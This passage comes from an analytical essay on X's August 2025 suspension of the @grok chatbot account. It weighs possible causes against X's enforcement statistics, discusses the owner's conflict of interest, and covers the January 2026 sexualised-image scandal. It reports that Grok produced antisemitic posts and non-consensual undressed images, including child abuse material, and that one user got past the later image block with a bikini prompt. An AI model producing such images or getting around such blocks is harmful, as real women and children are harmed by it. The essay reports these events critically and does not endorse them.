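| Platform manipulation and spam | 335,675,897 | 335,492,554 | 183,343 |
| Abuse, harassment and hateful conduct | 940,218 | 340 | 939,878 |
| Non-consensual nudity | 51,449 | 0 | 51,449 |
| Private content | 2,188 | 0 | 2,188 |

X rarely suspended accounts for hateful conduct alone. Users filed 56.6 million reports under that policy. X removed or labelled about 6.1 million posts but suspended only 2,326 accounts, roughly one for every 2,600 of those posts.

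### Weighing the possible causes

These figures make one of Grok's more plausible explanations less likely, that an automated filter had suspended it for hate speech. Software made only 340 of the 940,218 suspensions for abuse, harassment and hateful conduct. Unless X had changed its practice by August 2025, a person would normally have had to approve the suspension, and a moderator would be unlikely to knowingly suspend the owner's chatbot.

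Software suspends enormous numbers of accounts for spam. The @grok account shows much of the behavior that spam filters are built to detect, since it posts automated replies to strangers all day. X presumably exempts it, but if that exemption failed, the filter would have suspended it by mistake. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and none of Grok's quoted explanations mentioned spam. Most of the 336 million suspended accounts were probably fakes with little resemblance to @grok, so the total makes a spam error look more likely than it was.

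X has made similar mistakes. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that X reinstated 99% of the accounts affected by a wave of wrongful suspensions, though some users had spent days or weeks appealing. In February 2026, according to PiunikaWeb, X's product lead, Nikita Bier, warned that X might suspend any account that didn't have a human tapping on the screen. He told developers who wanted to connect a bot to use the official interface for bots.

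Mass reporting is possible but less convincing. According to X's help pages, reports of spammy or abusive behaviour can get an account temporarily disabled, and X blamed malicious reporting for a rise in complaints about child exploitation and non-consensual nudity in late 2024. But 56.6 million reports of hateful conduct led to so few suspensions that the number of reports alone usually can't be enough to get an account suspended. The quick reversal is consistent with a slip by an employee, but equally consistent with any other mistake.

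X forbids attacks on national or ethnic groups, but accusing two governments of genocide is not, on its face, such an attack. X's separate policy on abuse also exempts criticism of "institutions, practices and ideas". If X suspended Grok for its Gaza posts, it probably misapplied the rule, although filters and moderators do misjudge posts on such subjects.

Antisemitic posts like Grok's in July would have broken the rule, but no outlet has published an example from the days before the August suspension. The "dog whistle" replies called other people's pictures antisemitic, which was foolish but hardly an attack on Jews.

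The timing best fits the adult-content explanation, because Grok's last reply before the suspension concerned a pornographic video. But X permits consensual pornography if users label it and don't display it prominently. It bans sharing intimate images without consent and publishing private information such as home addresses, but Grok's reply may have done neither. Grok also attributed the suspension to X's "sensitive media policy", which X (2025) had already split into separate policies on adult and violent content.

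After its return, the account kept making the kinds of posts it had supposedly been suspended for. It called the war in Gaza a genocide, and Harikrishnan describes a reply that listed a performer's full name, tattoos and usernames on other sites. If X meant the suspension as a penalty for either, xAI apparently did nothing to prevent a repeat.

### Censorship or a mistake?

Many people suspected that X had punished Grok for criticising Israel, and The New Arab gave the Gaza posts as the reason in its headline. February's instruction protecting Musk and Trump, Musk's complaints about the chatbot's politics and the disappearance of so many of its posts gave them some grounds for suspicion. Users had only Musk's word that the suspension was an error, and he had an obvious interest in saying so.

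The suspension would have been a strange way to silence Grok about Gaza, though. xAI could have drawn far less attention by deleting the posts or changing the system prompt. The suspension made headlines around the world and did not stop the accusation.

A mistake is the better explanation on this evidence, because it accounts for the short duration and the unchanged behaviour without requiring Musk to have lied. But outsiders would have seen much the same thing if one employee had suspended the account deliberately and another had overruled the decision. Even if the suspension was accidental, the company could still have censored Grok by deliberately deleting its replies afterwards.

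### Why suspension suits a chatbot badly

X designed its penalties for people. X explains in *Our approach to policy development and enforcement philosophy* that, except after the worst violations, it first shows users the offending post, tells them which rule they broke and gives them a chance to do better. Grok can't learn from this, because suspending the account changes neither the model nor its instructions. A suspension can teach xAI's employees something, but they don't write Grok's replies, so they would have to change the software to apply the lesson.

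The volume of Grok's posts is another difficulty. X acted on 0.0178% of all posts in late 2024. At that rate, the 169,137 replies that Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs collected would include about 30 that X would have acted on, even if Grok's posts were no worse than the average user's. X considers past violations when it chooses a penalty, so an account that posts a lot can build up a bad record even with an ordinary rate of violations.

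Users also choose what Grok talks about, and some try to provoke offensive replies. X's terms make content "the sole responsibility of the person who originated" it. For a reply from @grok, the originator might be xAI, which built and runs the bot, or the user who asked for something offensive. X can suspend a user who misuses Grok, but this won't help when an innocent question gets an offensive answer.

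Even while @grok is suspended, the model remains available in Grok's own app. The company can act more narrowly by deleting a bad post, but by then people have seen it and taken screenshots. It can also add a filter that checks replies before they appear, as xAI said it had done in July.

Editing the system prompt is quick and affects every later reply, but a change meant for one subject can alter answers on others. Quick fixes also don't always work. Amin (2025) notes that users were still running into the surname fault days after xAI announced a fix for the July posts. Retraining can change the model's underlying tendencies, so it might remove a problem that instructions only suppress. But it takes longer, and xAI would have to test whether it had made something else worse.

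The company can also switch off the feature causing trouble. This is crude, but it doesn't rely on the model following an instruction, and it leaves the rest of the service running. It works only if users can't reach the feature another way.

### Moderating an account you own

xAI owned X in August 2025, so a single company wrote the rules, decided whether @grok had broken them and stood to profit from the account. That gave it a reason to be lenient. It also gave it a reason to remove posts that embarrassed Musk or worried advertisers, even if they broke no rule.

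Most of the usual safeguards depend on a suspended user wanting to contest the decision. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons and let users contest decisions internally. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms overturned about 30% of the 165 million decisions users contested this way. When X suspended @grok, any statement of reasons would have gone to X's own parent company, which could have the account restored and had no need to appeal or publish the notice.

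X's published figures give totals for each policy but don't explain individual suspensions, so outsiders can't use them to fill the gap. X has also resisted some disclosure. In March 2025, a federal court barred California from enforcing parts of its reporting law against X, and the company left the sections covering those parts out of the report it filed the next month.

xAI's silence in August contrasts with its explanations of the "white genocide" posts in May and the antisemitic ones in July. On those occasions it named a cause and promised changes. There may be an innocent reason for the difference. The earlier failures had put offensive material in front of the public for hours, while this one had briefly taken a chatbot offline and was already over. Even so, one sentence naming the rule or the system involved would have answered Grok's claim about Gaza far better than "dumb error"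 did. It might also have revealed how X's filters work, or what special treatment @grok receives.

### The image restrictions of January 2026

The sexualised images that Grok produced less than five months later were a much more serious test. Futurism dates the surge to 28–31 December 2025, when large numbers of X users began asking Grok to undress women and girls in photographs, often starting with a request for "a tiny bikini". The results included child sexual abuse material. Researchers had long expected, according to Lawfare, that such images would come mainly from freely downloadable models and circulate in private, but Grok posted them in public threads. In a press report among the hearing documents of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), experts on online harassment called the spread on X unique for its public nature and scale.

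X's rules were much clearer here than they had been on Gaza. They prohibited explicit images of people without their consent, "whether the content is AI-generated or organically created", and X said it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation. It had suspended almost 1.8 million accounts for such exploitation in the second half of 2024, but @grok stayed online. Musk's first public comment, on 2 January, was a laughing emoji. India gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing about the images.

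On 9 January, the account announced that only paying subscribers could now generate and edit images. Subscribers have payment details on file, so the police could in theory trace them more easily. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Fortune (2026) that people could easily give false information or use temporary payment methods.

X went further on 14 January, when its safety team said the @grok account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. The ban on altering pictures of real people in this way covered paying and non-paying users in every country, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, from deeplearning.ai. The block did not always work at first. In *X says it's stopping Grok from putting real people in bikinis*, Molla describes a subscriber who asked Grok to put X's announcement "in a bikini" and got a picture of a woman, apparently not a real one.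 Molla, who did not subscribe, was then able to make the woman look younger.

Restricting image generation was a better remedy than suspending the account, because it addressed the harmful feature and kept text answers available. But xAI could have done it in the first days, and did so only after about two weeks of public anger and government pressure. X had taken @grok offline in August for what Musk called an error, yet in January, when it had strong grounds to act against the account, it was slow to use even the milder remedy. That delay is better evidence of a conflict of interest than anything that happened in August.

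Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into the matter on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act two weeks later. US state attorneys general, including California's, also began to act that month. Investigators can often compel a company to hand over internal records, but no authority is known to have opened an investigation into the August suspension.
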